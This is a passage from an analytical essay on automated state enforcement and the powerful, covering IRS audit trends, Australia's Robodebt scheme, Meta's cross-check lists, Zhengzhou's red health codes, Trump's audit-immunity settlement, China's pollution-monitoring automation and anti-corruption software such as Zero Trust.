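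| Partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 | 2,932 | 2,248 |
| Corporations with assets of $250 million or more | 1,400 | 1,263 | 1,483 | 1,629 | 1,593 |

The table does not show a general decline in audits of powerful taxpayers. Audits of large corporations rose in 2025, and the IRS plans more. Very rich people also remain more likely than most to face an audit. For the 2021 tax year, the IRS had examined 6.6% of those with incomes of $10 million or more, and 0.9% of those with $1 million to $5 million.

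Automated work held up much better than audits. The IRS paused many automatic letters during the pandemic and restarted several kinds in 2024. CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* reports that in 2025 the IRS sent about 3.2 million notices to people who had not filed returns, after sending none in 2023. Between 2024 and 2025, revenue from collecting known debts barely changed, at about $82 billion, while revenue from audits fell 35%, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion.

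Audits also became more standardised. The additional tax that the IRS proposed after audits by mail rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in 2025, but the amount from in-person audits was $5 billion lower than in 2023. This shift could reduce compliance in the longer term. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that people generally comply much better after an in-person audit, whereas an audit by mail sometimes makes them comply less.

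The IRS argues that better technology can make up for a smaller staff. Its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, writes in the budget document that AI and better data let the agency find serious noncompliance more precisely and concentrate on higher-value cases. Treasury officials also pointed to a 12% rise in enforcement revenue in the first five months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald.

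That rise is weak evidence about whether the IRS is choosing better cases, because most enforcement revenue comes from debts the agency already knows about, and an audit can take years to produce any money. A more direct measure is the number of individual audits completed per full-time employee working on them, which fell from 103 in 2023 to 71 in 2025. Harder cases would also lower that number, so the drop does not refute the agency's claim. A better test would be whether audits of rich people and partnerships start finding more unpaid tax per case, and the partnership results so far are not encouraging.

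### Robodebt

The IRS at least had some evidence about each taxpayer it challenged. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients using a calculation that could not show whether they owed anything.

Australians on unemployment benefits and similar payments had to report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held annual figures. When the two sets of records disagreed, officials had traditionally treated this as a reason to investigate, often by asking an employer for pay records. From 2015, the government automated the process, first in a pilot and then nationally. When the system lacked fortnightly figures, it divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

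Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims A$550 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$100. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 × 13 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

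Averaging is reliable for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary. The scheme was therefore most likely to be wrong about casual workers and people who had been out of work for part of the year.

The government also reversed the burden of proof. The letters asked recipients to confirm or correct the income figures, sometimes for work from years before. If they did not answer or could no longer find their payslips, the government could use the averaged figure to calculate a debt. It could then take the money from their benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors. Officials saved the cost of investigating by passing that work to people who were often less able to do it. At its height, the scheme produced about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as officials had previously handled in a year.

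Some recipients won their appeals. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the administrative tribunal, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, though an appeal would have risked a binding ruling, and it kept raising debts against other recipients. It conceded only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato, a local government employee, challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

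By the time the court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. The commission's findings led to a further legal challenge, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

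### Budgets, statutes or algorithms?

Software may have little effect on whom enforcement targets first. Legislators decide what the law requires and how much money an agency gets, and officials may simply program computers to carry out those decisions. If so, an agency with the same laws and budget but no algorithms would pursue the same people.

The recent history of the IRS gives this explanation some support. When Congress provided more money, the agency hired staff and audited many more high earners, and it audited fewer of them once the money and staff were gone. The high audit rate for the EITC also has a political origin. Elzayn and colleagues trace it to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit and the Clinton administration agreed to enforce it more strictly.

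Cost also explains why an understaffed agency would prefer to look for overclaimed credits. The researchers estimate that an EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 in employees' time if the taxpayer has substantial business income, and about $23 otherwise. Switching to a search for all underreported tax would raise the share of these more expensive audits from 3% to 93%, and the average cost from about $33 to $345. Each audit would find about $10,200 instead of $6,000, so the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. But an agency that could not hire more staff would find less tax overall, because it could do only about a tenth as many audits.

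The financial case for auditing is stronger for richer people across the whole income range. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) uses the IRS's internal accounts to estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing the top 10% of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. If Congress only wanted to raise money, it would have little reason to cut funding for audits of high earners.

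The law explains less of the racial gap in audits than the IRS's budget does. Congress sets the rules for which children a taxpayer can claim, and it requires agencies to measure improper payments, which means doing some random audits. But it does not require the IRS to pursue overclaimed credits ahead of other underreported tax. The budget does not explain the whole gap either. When Elzayn and colleagues held the share of expensive audits constant and changed only the goal of the audits, the gap was smaller than the actual one, so the IRS could have reduced it somewhat without more money.

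In Australia, the statute made the scheme unlawful. The royal commission found that government lawyers had warned about income averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. Money explains the scheme better than any legal requirement does, since ministers expected it to save more than A$1 billion. But the scheme's budget could not have paid officials to investigate hundreds of thousands of small, old discrepancies one at a time. Automation made the people with those discrepancies seem worth pursuing because it cut the cost of accusing them to almost nothing.

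Lower costs could eventually make it practical to audit richer people too. The IRS has said it will study whether it can check more business income by mail, for example by asking for proof of the expenses taxpayers deduct. That might work for a self-employed plumber who keeps receipts, but a partnership with a hundred thousand partners would be much harder to audit by mail.

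## Who can exempt or target people by changing the system?

Automated tax enforcement fell mostly on people with simple finances, and this required no favouritism by IRS staff. But an official who does want to spare a friend or punish a critic can do so by changing a system's rules, thresholds, data, exemptions or overrides. Configuration control is the power to set these. On a road policed by cameras, for example, an official could exempt a minister by adding his number plate to a list, without needing the cooperation of every traffic officer on his route.

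### Settings that can replace an order

| Setting | What it controls | How someone could misuse it in a network of traffic cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption list | Whom the system skips or treats more leniently | Add a minister's number plate |
| Threshold | How serious or certain a violation must be before the system acts | Allow an extra 15 mph on the road to a rich suburb |
| Data input | What information the system uses | Leave out the records that link company cars to their drivers |
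| Manual flag | Whom the system treats as a suspect, whatever the other data show | Mark a journalist's car as stolen, so that police stop it |
| Override | Whether a result stands | Cancel a friend's fine |

These settings also have legitimate uses. Ambulances belong on an exemption list, every camera needs some threshold, and an agency must be able to override its software to correct the software's mistakes. The existence of a list is therefore weak evidence of favouritism. It is more useful to know who can add a name, for what reasons, and who would find out.

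Some settings are harder to detect than others. A cancelled fine leaves a record of both the fine and the cancellation, but an exempt car is never recorded as a violation, so an auditor who checked a sample of cases would find nothing wrong. A threshold can favor people without naming them. Suppose a social media company removes posts when its software is 80% sure that they break a rule, but waits for 95% certainty if the account has more than a million followers. That rule mostly protects famous people. In courts, the rule that determines which judge hears a case is a comparable setting.

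### Meta's cross-check lists

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives some accounts extra protection when it enforces its rules, through a programme called cross-check. Meta enforces its own rules rather than laws, and the heaviest penalty is usually losing an account. But few public agencies enforce rules at that scale, and outsiders have learned an unusual amount about how the exemptions worked.

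The Wall Street Journal revealed the details in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. It reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta created and funds through a trust. The Board can overrule the company on individual posts but can only make recommendations about policy. It published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* in December 2022.

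When software or a moderator decided that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed it without further review. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up and other people could keep sharing it while it went through more reviews:

1. A regional team with knowledge of the local language and context examined it.
2. If that team found a violation, the post went to the Early Response Team, the first group with the power to remove it. This team could also excuse a post because it was newsworthy or did not offend the spirit of a rule.
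3. In difficult or risky cases, the team consulted policy, communications and legal staff.
4. A few cases went to the company's global leadership.

A post could go through five reviews, including the original decision, before Meta acted. If any later reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

This procedure protects harmless posts well, but it also gives posts that break the rules several chances to be cleared. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer judges 90% of posts correctly and independently of the others. If software wrongly flags a harmless post, there is a 99% chance that at least one of two further reviewers will clear it (1 − 0.1²). A post that breaks the rules has a 19% chance of being cleared by at least one of two further reviewers (1 − 0.9²) and a 34% chance with four (1 − 0.9⁴).

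Listed users could also benefit from exceptions that most people never had access to. Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies applied to everyone, but the Board called such statements misleading because only specialised teams could apply the policies that depended on context. Cross-check sent those teams about 0.01% of flagged content, or roughly 10,000 pieces a day, based on the 100 million or so enforcement attempts Meta was making daily at the time.

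### Who was on the lists

Meta enrolled accounts in six categories, including government and civic accounts, media organisations, businesses, accounts that Meta had wrongly penalised, and accounts whose removal could create legal risks for the company. The business category covered advertisers and celebrities.

Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake when it decided whom to enrol. Its highest sensitivity rating meant that a case might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. The Board concluded that a key purpose of the lists was to avoid provoking people who could contact senior executives or create a public controversy. Meta therefore protected some accounts from its rules partly because their owners had influence over the people who enforced them.

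Most listings expired after a year unless Meta renewed them, but those of government and civic accounts had no default expiry date. Meta had no comprehensive way to identify journalists and human rights defenders who might need protection in a given country, though it had emphasised such people when it explained the programme to the Board. A listing also gave no protection when a government asked Meta to remove content. Specialised staff could remove it immediately, whoever had posted it.

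The Board repeatedly asked to see the list of protected accounts. Meta refused to give names, citing users' privacy. Almost five months after the first request, it supplied limited, anonymous data. For a quarter of the Instagram accounts, the data included little beyond the account's existence. The Board could not compare, for instance, how many dissidents and how many state officials Meta protected in a particular country.

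### What a delay was worth

Meta took more than five days on average to reach a final decision on a listed user's post. The average was about 12 days for users in the United States and 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria. One decision took 222 days.

Meta acknowledged that posts get most of their views while they are new. If a post receives half of its remaining views each day, removing it after an hour would prevent about 97% of its total views, while removing it after five days would prevent about 3%. A listed user whose post is removed after five days could therefore receive the same penalty as an ordinary user whose post is removed after an hour, but lose almost none of the views.

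In the best-known case, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. According to press reports cited by the Oversight Board, the material stayed online for more than a day and, by an internal review's count, was viewed 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. The Board found it hard to see why, if Meta had been ranking cases by severity, such a serious violation on an account with more than 100 million followers would not have gone to the front of the queue.

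Meta also had exemptions that involved no review, which it called "technical corrections". When software or a moderator tried to penalise an account that was exempt from that particular rule, the system automatically blocked the penalty. Meta told the Board that it applied about a thousand of these corrections a day, mainly for spam and impersonation, and that only four remained active in September 2022.

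Different teams had been able to add corrections to the same account. Some accounts received so many that they faced few penalties of any kind, a result Meta described as inadvertent. If that is right, these accounts became nearly exempt from the rules without anyone deciding they should be.

### Did the lists prevent mistakes?

Meta defended cross-check by saying that the company makes many enforcement errors and that the program corrects some of the most damaging ones. Even with 99% accuracy, 100 million enforcement attempts a day would produce a million mistakes. Meta gave examples of journalists who lost posts for reporting on banned armed groups, and of people who shared photographs of breast reconstruction. Company officials also said that without the lists, a wrongful removal could interrupt the flow of information during a natural disaster.

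Its main evidence was the overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that reviewers later cleared. For listed users, this rate ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. So in some periods most of the posts that cross-check protected were acceptable, while in others most of them broke the rules and stayed online while awaiting review.

A high overturn rate is weak evidence, because reviewers afraid of annoying a famous user would also clear many posts. Meta's research found that reviewers sometimes cleared posts wrongly. Meta did not give the Board data showing that cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, or data comparing the penalties for listed and unlisted accounts.

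Ordinary users also needed protection from mistakes, and in 2021 Meta began to extend cross-check to posts from any account. An algorithm ranked flagged posts by factors including how likely the flag was to be a mistake and how many people the post might reach. In early 2022, reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of the posts they examined in this part of the programme.

But the regional teams had to review listed users' posts first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. The Board thought it highly likely that Meta was penalising many harmless posts that its algorithm had already flagged as doubtful. Meta could have hired more reviewers, so the shortage was partly its own choice.

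### What Meta changed

Meta had revised cross-check before the Board reported. It had opened part of the program to every user and, in 2022, introduced general criteria for the lists and regular audits. The Board made 32 further recommendations. It wanted Meta to separate accounts that mattered for human rights from those that mattered for business, publish the criteria for both and let users apply. It also wanted Meta to publicly label the protected accounts of state officials, political candidates and business partners, hide severe violations during the extra review, and remove protection from business accounts that often broke the rules.

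Meta accepted many of these ideas in part, in replies last updated in October 2024. It agreed to distinguish business accounts from public-interest ones "wherever possible" and to use reviewers who know the local language where it could. It said it would publish the categories of protected account but not all the detailed criteria, because people might use them to manipulate the system. It refused to accept applications for protection. It also declined to ask listed users to promise explicitly to follow the rules, because that would reveal who was on the lists.

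The Board had also recommended that more than one employee help add each account to the list. Meta replied that this would divert staff from urgent cases and that yearly audits and quality checks could achieve the same aim. Meta's legal and partnerships teams judged who qualified for three of the six categories, so staff who managed relations with important users still helped decide whom to protect. In April 2024 Meta renamed the list-based part of the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

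In January 2025, Meta announced a broader change: it would generally wait for a user to complain before acting on less serious violations. This should reduce wrongful removals for everybody and so make a place on the lists less valuable, though the announcement did not abolish the lists.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

Whoever controls a system's configuration can also use it to punish people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese cities and provinces ran phone apps that gave each person a coloured health code. A green code allowed its holder into public places. A red code, meant for people who were or might be infected, required its holder to quarantine and stay off public transport.

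In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors from across China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest and demand their money. In June, many found their health codes had turned red, though they said they had followed the rules.

China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports the findings of the city's discipline authorities. Feng Xianbin, a senior Communist Party official who headed the social governance department of the city's epidemic control centre, made the decision with his deputy, Zhang Linlin. They passed it to two officials responsible for social stability and health codes, and to a deputy manager of the city's big data company. Those three arranged for depositors' health codes to turn red if the depositors scanned a code in Henan. In all, 1,317 depositors received red codes,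 of whom 446 had already arrived in the province and 871 were elsewhere.

The five needed no false test results and no court order. They also had the help of guards and transport staff across the city, who could turn depositors away without knowing they were depositors. A guard who might have refused to break up a protest had no obvious reason to refuse to check a health code. The software did not entirely replace the police. Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed depositors and sent them home.

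The depositors exposed the scheme by complaining online and to journalists. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes a woman in Zhengzhou whose code turned red on 14 June, along with the codes of four relatives on the same household registration. After heavy press coverage, all five codes turned green the same day. Another depositor got a red code for Zhengzhou when she scanned the city's QR code from her home in Qingdao, in another province. Her Qingdao code turned red a week later.

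More than a thousand people knew that their codes were wrong, and depositors were already in contact through online groups, so they could work out what they had in common. If only insiders could have revealed the scheme, it might have stayed secret, because so few people took part in it.

The city's discipline authorities announced an investigation on a Friday and published the result the following Wednesday. Feng lost his Party and government posts. Zhang Linlin received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. These were disciplinary measures, not criminal penalties.

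Many depositors found the official account unconvincing. According to Sixth Tone, it did not explain how the officials had obtained the details of customers at four banks. The account blamed Feng and his deputy for acting without authorisation, but the public had no way to check whether anyone more senior had approved the plan.

Red codes reappeared about two weeks later. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that nine depositors in different provinces found their codes red on 8 July, although they had not left their cities. One said about 400 depositors had been planning to go to Zhengzhou that day. The city's big data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade the previous night and said it had corrected the errors by 8 a.m.

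The reports fit either explanation. Jia Mei, a depositor, saw a red code at 6 a.m. and called the Zhengzhou hotline two hours later, and her code turned green within minutes. Somebody might have changed it because of her call, or the call might have coincided with the repair. A random fault would be unlikely to pick out depositors of the same four banks, but an upgrade could have accidentally restored the June settings if the city had never fully deleted them.

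A commentary in the state-run *People's Daily* called for severe punishment. On 10 July, hundreds of depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway, and plainclothes security men broke up the protest by force.

### An exemption by agreement

Powerful people can also exempt themselves by signing a document. In January 2026, President Donald Trump, his sons Donald Jr. and Eric, and the Trump Organization sued the IRS and the Treasury for $10 billion because a former contractor had leaked Trump's tax returns. Trump was suing a government he led. In May, the Justice Department agreed to a settlement that included a fund of about $1.8 billion for people the administration considered victims of unfair government targeting.

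The settlement also protected the plaintiffs from tax audits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general and Trump's former personal lawyer, signed a one-page document to that effect, dated 19 May. Hussein (2026), in *As Blanche's path to confirmation is cleared, Trump's tax audit immunity remains*, reports that the document "forever barred and precluded" the United States from examining or prosecuting the plaintiffs' current tax filings. It also covered "related or affiliated" individuals.

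This protection could be worth a great deal to Trump. An investigation by the New York Times and ProPublica, cited in *Todd Blanche Kept Trump's Tax Audit Shield* (Lee, 2026), found that he could owe more than $100 million if he lost a dispute over tax breaks on his Chicago skyscraper. The public does not know whether the IRS is still auditing those tax breaks. Most Americans would gain little from a similar promise because the IRS audits few of them, but it has regularly audited sitting presidents to avoid suspicion of special treatment.

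The fund was the first part of the deal that the administration dropped. Strohm (2026) reported in June, in *Trump to drop $1.8B fund in IRS deal, keeps tax probe ban*, that the administration would abandon the fund but keep the audit protection. In early August, Blanche formally rescinded the fund to win over two Republican senators, John Cornyn and Thom Tillis, who had threatened to oppose his confirmation as attorney general.

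Blanche also said in writing that the audit protection covered only the parties to the lawsuit and only claims open at the time of the settlement. The IRS could still examine any returns they filed later. Cornyn and Tillis accepted this and said they would support him.

Blanche may not have conceded anything. The Justice Department told *Time* that he had restated his earlier testimony about what the May document meant. New York University's Tax Law Center said the new statement did "nothing to change" the deal. The center also argued that the Justice Department can settle only tax matters that the IRS has referred to it. The IRS had referred a privacy lawsuit, not a dispute about what Trump owed.

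Federal law forbids the president and the president's employees from starting or stopping an audit of a particular taxpayer. Hussein explains that the law exempts the attorney general, whom the president can fire at any time. The main rule against political interference in audits therefore does not cover Blanche, who signed the document, though the exemption does not settle whether he had the authority to grant this immunity.

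Trump had a real grievance because his tax returns were leaked, and governments often settle lawsuits to avoid the risk of losing. The remedy is harder to defend, because a leak may justify compensation but has no bearing on whether the returns were correct.

### What the courts have done

On 13 July, US District Judge Kathleen Williams ruled that Trump had brought the lawsuit in bad faith. She also ruled that the audit protection had no "basis in law" (Tillman, 2026, *Judge rules Trump IRS immunity deal has no 'basis in law'*). She was acting on a motion from 35 former federal judges, according to *Eleventh Circuit Smacks Down Trump's Bid to Block Sanctions in IRS Case* (Litman, 2026), a commentary critical of the settlement. She found that Trump had controlled both sides of the case, but said this was not a final ruling on whether anyone had defrauded the court.

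Williams left the audit protection in place, but she referred one of Trump's personal lawyers to the disciplinary authorities in Florida and barred the parties from citing the settlement in future legal proceedings. Trump therefore could not use the deal in court to stop an audit. But her order does not require the IRS to audit him, so he stays protected as long as the agency does nothing. Some claims could expire while the case continues, although the IRS's usual three-year time limit is longer for large omissions and does not apply to fraud.

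Trump appealed at the end of July. On 29 September, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, declined to suspend the sanctions during the appeal, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to pause sanctions against Trump lawyers in IRS settlement* (2026). Trump's lawyers and the Justice Department had argued that the order violated the constitutional right to free speech. At the end of October, the government again asked the court to reverse the order, according to Law360's *Gov't Urges 11th Circ. To Lift Sanctions Over Trump-IRS Deal*. The audit protection was still in effect in mid-November, according to *Trump Family SHIELDED From IRS Audits Despite Judge SHREDDING The Deal* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter.

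Others have tried to undo the exemption through legislation and a lawsuit. Law360's *Senate Dems Look To Put Nail In Trump-IRS Immunity Deal* describes a bill that Senate Democrats introduced in July to cancel the exemption and prohibit similar deals. Law360's *Updated 'Slush Fund' Suit Challenges Trump's Audit Immunity* reports that the union representing IRS workers joined a lawsuit in Virginia in August, arguing that the exemption could expose its members to criminal liability.

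### Who noticed, and who could reverse it

| | Meta's cross-check | Zhengzhou's red codes | Trump's audit protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Meta's staff, using the company's own criteria | Two city officials, through three others | The acting attorney general, in a settlement with the president who had appointed him |
| Who could see it | Meta's staff, then the public after a leak, though the names remain secret | The depositors, and the public within days | Anyone, because the Justice Department published the document |
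| Was it reversed? | No, but Meta revised it | Yes, though red codes reappeared in July | Not by mid-November 2026, but a judge restricted its use |

Punishing people through a system is harder to hide than exempting them from it. Each depositor with a red code knew that something was wrong and had a reason to complain. An exemption has no such victim, and the people it favours may not know about it and will not object if they do. Meta did not tell users that they were on a list, and the public learned the details because an employee copied documents.

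Trump's audit protection was public for a different reason. A document that binds the government "forever" is useful only if its beneficiaries can show it to later officials. An unpublished setting in an enforcement system attracts less attention, but the next administrator can delete it.

Even when such changes were discovered, whether they were reversed depended on who objected and what power they had over the people responsible. In Zhengzhou, local officials had embarrassed a national government that relied on public trust in health codes, and their superiors could dismiss them. Cornyn and Tillis had a vote that Blanche needed, and they used it to end the fund but settled for a clarification of the audit protection. The Oversight Board could only make recommendations, and Meta chose which ones to accept.

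These cases probably make secret exemptions look easier to discover than they are, because undiscovered ones cannot appear in the comparison. They also show that a few people can create an exemption without software, since Blanche needed only one page. But that page gave the former judges and the senators something to challenge. If software selected every audit, an official could do much the same by adding a taxpayer's name to a list that nobody outside the agency could read.

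## Can automated enforcement catch the powerful?

An official who can edit a system's exemption list has little to fear from it. But when someone higher up controls the system, technology has sometimes exposed officials who had been breaking the rules for years without risk. The most carefully measured example comes from Chinese cities, where local governments were reporting cleaner air than they actually had.

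### Pollution that rose overnight

Chinese officials win promotion partly by meeting central government targets, and by the early 2010s cleaner air had become an important one. But the officials' own environmental bureaus collected the pollution readings and sent them to Beijing, where nobody validated them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number.

Public suspicion grew after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting its own hourly readings of fine particles, which were typically higher than the official figures. The central government then automated the national monitoring network. Stations now send their readings to Beijing and to public websites in real time, and the system raises an alert if neighbouring stations report conflicting readings.

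Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the changeover to estimate how much pollution officials had been hiding. The government ordered 74 cities to automate by 1 January 2013 and another 116 by 1 January 2014. Each city switched all of its stations on a single day. The economists had data from before and after the switch for 654 stations in 123 cities. For each station, they fitted one trend to the earlier readings and another to the later ones, then measured the gap between the two trends on the day of the switch. The instruments for measuring PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, stayed the same, so honest reporting should have produced no gap.

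Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from US consulates showed no such jump, so the air had not changed. Cities that automated at the start of 2013 kept reporting roughly 24% to 32% more PM10 for the next year, relative to cities that had yet to switch.

Officials seem to have falsified mainly the PM10 readings, which affected their careers because PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% after automation, and reported sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

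Some cities had hidden far more pollution than others. Among 74 cities with good enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and in 12 the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities underreported more, but cities where more civil servants had been convicted of corruption did not clearly do so. This suggests that many otherwise law-abiding officials also understated pollution when their promotion depended on the figures.

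The timing of the switch may weaken the study. About half of the first group of cities automated before their deadline, so officials could have picked a season when pollution was falling to disguise the jump. Greenstone and colleagues found a larger jump, of 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the deadline, so the main estimate may be too low. Another 49 cities had stopped reporting PM10 for more than two months before they switched, which made it hard to estimate how much each had hidden.

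The study measures honesty in reporting, but accurate readings do not oblige anyone to act on them. In *When Growth Stumbles, Pollute?*, Du and Li (2023) found that higher US tariffs during the trade war worsened China's air quality, several years after the automated network began running. They treat this as a trade-off officials make between growth and environmental enforcement.

Still, mayors and city Party secretaries are powerful locally, and automation removed a way to deceive that dozens of them had been using. The monitors gave the officials' superiors and the public a clearer view of one kind of conduct, closer to the full visibility assumed in the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model.

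### The best free parking in New York

Better detection would have made little difference to the United Nations diplomats who parked illegally in Manhattan. The city already ticketed their cars, but diplomatic immunity meant that it couldn't make them pay. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in the city's data between November 1997 and the end of 2002, worth over $18 million. In 43% of cases the diplomat had stopped in a no-standing loading zone, typically a driveway or business entrance, and in another 7% the diplomat had blocked a fire hydrant.

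Some of the diplomats obeyed the rules anyway. Those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan left no unpaid tickets in those five years, while Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 each per year and Egypt's 141. In general, diplomats from more corrupt countries broke the rules more often. But without enforcement, violations increased the longer a diplomat had been in New York, and they rose fastest proportionally among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level.

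In October 2002 the State Department gave New York permission to revoke the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The authorities made an example of 30 countries by taking plates from their vehicles, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%. Kuwait's average dropped to 0.15 unpaid violations per diplomat per year. Total violations, including those diplomats had paid, fell by more than 90%, so most of the drop came from diplomats parking legally more often rather than paying their tickets sooner. The city could also ask the State Department to deduct unpaid fines from a country's foreign aid, but never did.

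There was no comparison group of diplomats who kept their immunity, and violations had already dropped once, after the attacks of September 2001. But the decline in late 2002 was so abrupt and large that another cause is unlikely.

In the terms of the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model, exposure (ρ) for this one offence rose from almost zero to a substantial level, and behaviour changed within weeks. The penalty was an inconvenience and required no new technology. It worked because the State Department was willing to let the city impose it, and the diplomats had no authority over the department or the city. Software that catches powerful offenders achieves little if no one can penalise them.

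### Zero Trust

Officials may be able to get rid of a system that targets them. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed Zero Trust, China's best-known anti-corruption AI, with the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies. Almost all public knowledge of it comes from a single newspaper article, Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (2019), in the South China Morning Post.

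According to the article, the system could draw on more than 150 protected databases in central and local government. It mapped the relationships between officials, their relatives and their friends, and looked for events such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of someone close to an official. It then estimated how likely the event was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities if the likelihood passed a threshold. Researchers said it could even check satellite images to see whether a village had received the road the government paid for. Comparing sources makes lying harder, because an official who falsifies one record must make it agree with several others.

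Zero Trust reportedly caught 8,721 government employees committing offences including embezzlement, nepotism and abuse of power. Some went to prison, but most received a warning or minor punishment and kept their jobs. One of the scientists described this as a benefit, saying a superior could intervene before a small offence became a big one.

The 8,721 cases are few compared with the wider anti-corruption campaign. Chen reports that the Party had disciplined more than 1.4 million members and government employees since 2012, the same period the cases cover. The system ran in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative areas, which would have produced about 14,000 cases without any AI if cases fell evenly across the country. These places were relatively poor and isolated, so they may have had fewer officials than average, and the system may have found offences that inspectors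 would have missed. But the article does not compare the system with ordinary investigations, and its only information on accuracy is a researcher's remark that the AI was right "in most cases".

One researcher said the team had kept the system away from the centres of power to avoid provoking large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful bureaucrats, but they met resistance anyway. A discipline official in Xiushui county said no government officials had been willing to hand over the necessary data, although they usually gave in after some pressure. Others objected that no law or regulation gave a computer access to sensitive databases. By 2019, according to the researchers, Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province, had decommissioned the system.

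There is little evidence that officials turned the system off for being too efficient, the possibility raised in the article's headline. A researcher guessed that the local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", and none of them responded to Chen's requests for comment. They could also have had good reasons. The system was poor at explaining its conclusions, and its lack of legal authority was a fair objection, since it searched the bank records of officials' friends. Of the people who described the system from the inside, only Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, gave his name. He said that his agency was among the few still using it and was under "enormous pressure".

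### From a tender in Zhejiang to the top of the Party

Later Chinese systems have had stronger backing. In early 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and seven other agencies published guidelines on using AI in public tenders. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the agencies want AI tools to flag irregularities in bidding documents, supervise the committees that choose the winners and look for signs of bid-rigging. The tools would pass their findings to the authorities that enforce discipline and law.

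The same story describes a case from Zhejiang province in which AI flagged possible misconduct in the tenders for several public projects. In January 2025, the local anti-corruption agency detained Feng Jiang, who administered state-owned assets. Investigators found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders and, acting as a middleman, bribed members of the review committees. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. An investigator said his agency could not look at every project, so the software was useful because it supplied leads that people could follow.

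The details come from a documentary series by the state broadcaster, which had good reason to choose a success. But the method is plausible, because bid-rigging leaves patterns across many documents that nobody has time to read together. People with money and official connections commit tender fraud, so using automation to catch it is more likely to make enforcement equal than using it to catch unreported wages or small false benefit claims.

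But Feng was a minor official. A commentary by Stefanie Kam for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes other finds from 2025. In the city of Suihua, investigators used the language model DeepSeek to trace old-age subsidies still going to three dead people, and uncovered collusion by officials. In another case, Kam writes, DeepSeek took 72 hours to identify a bribery network that used 20 shell companies, which would have taken three months by hand.

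China does punish very powerful people. Kam lists two former defence ministers and a former justice minister among the recent targets, and a record 65 centrally managed officials were under investigation in 2025, according to official figures in Capital FM's *China enters ‘deep-water stage’ in anti-corruption fight*. Neither account says that AI found any of them. Several were also accused of political disloyalty, so corruption may not have been the only reason they were investigated.

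The Party's leaders decide how the discipline system treats senior figures. According to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, many of the Party's new disciplinary rules are vague, perhaps deliberately, which gives the Party more discretion over whom to punish. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) considers why President Xi Jinping purged a top general, Zhang, in January 2026. Possible reasons include corruption in military procurement under Zhang's watch and Zhang's gathering more power than Xi would tolerate. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Software that reported every suspicious transaction in the country would give Xi more cases to choose from, but it wouldn't oblige him to pursue them evenly.

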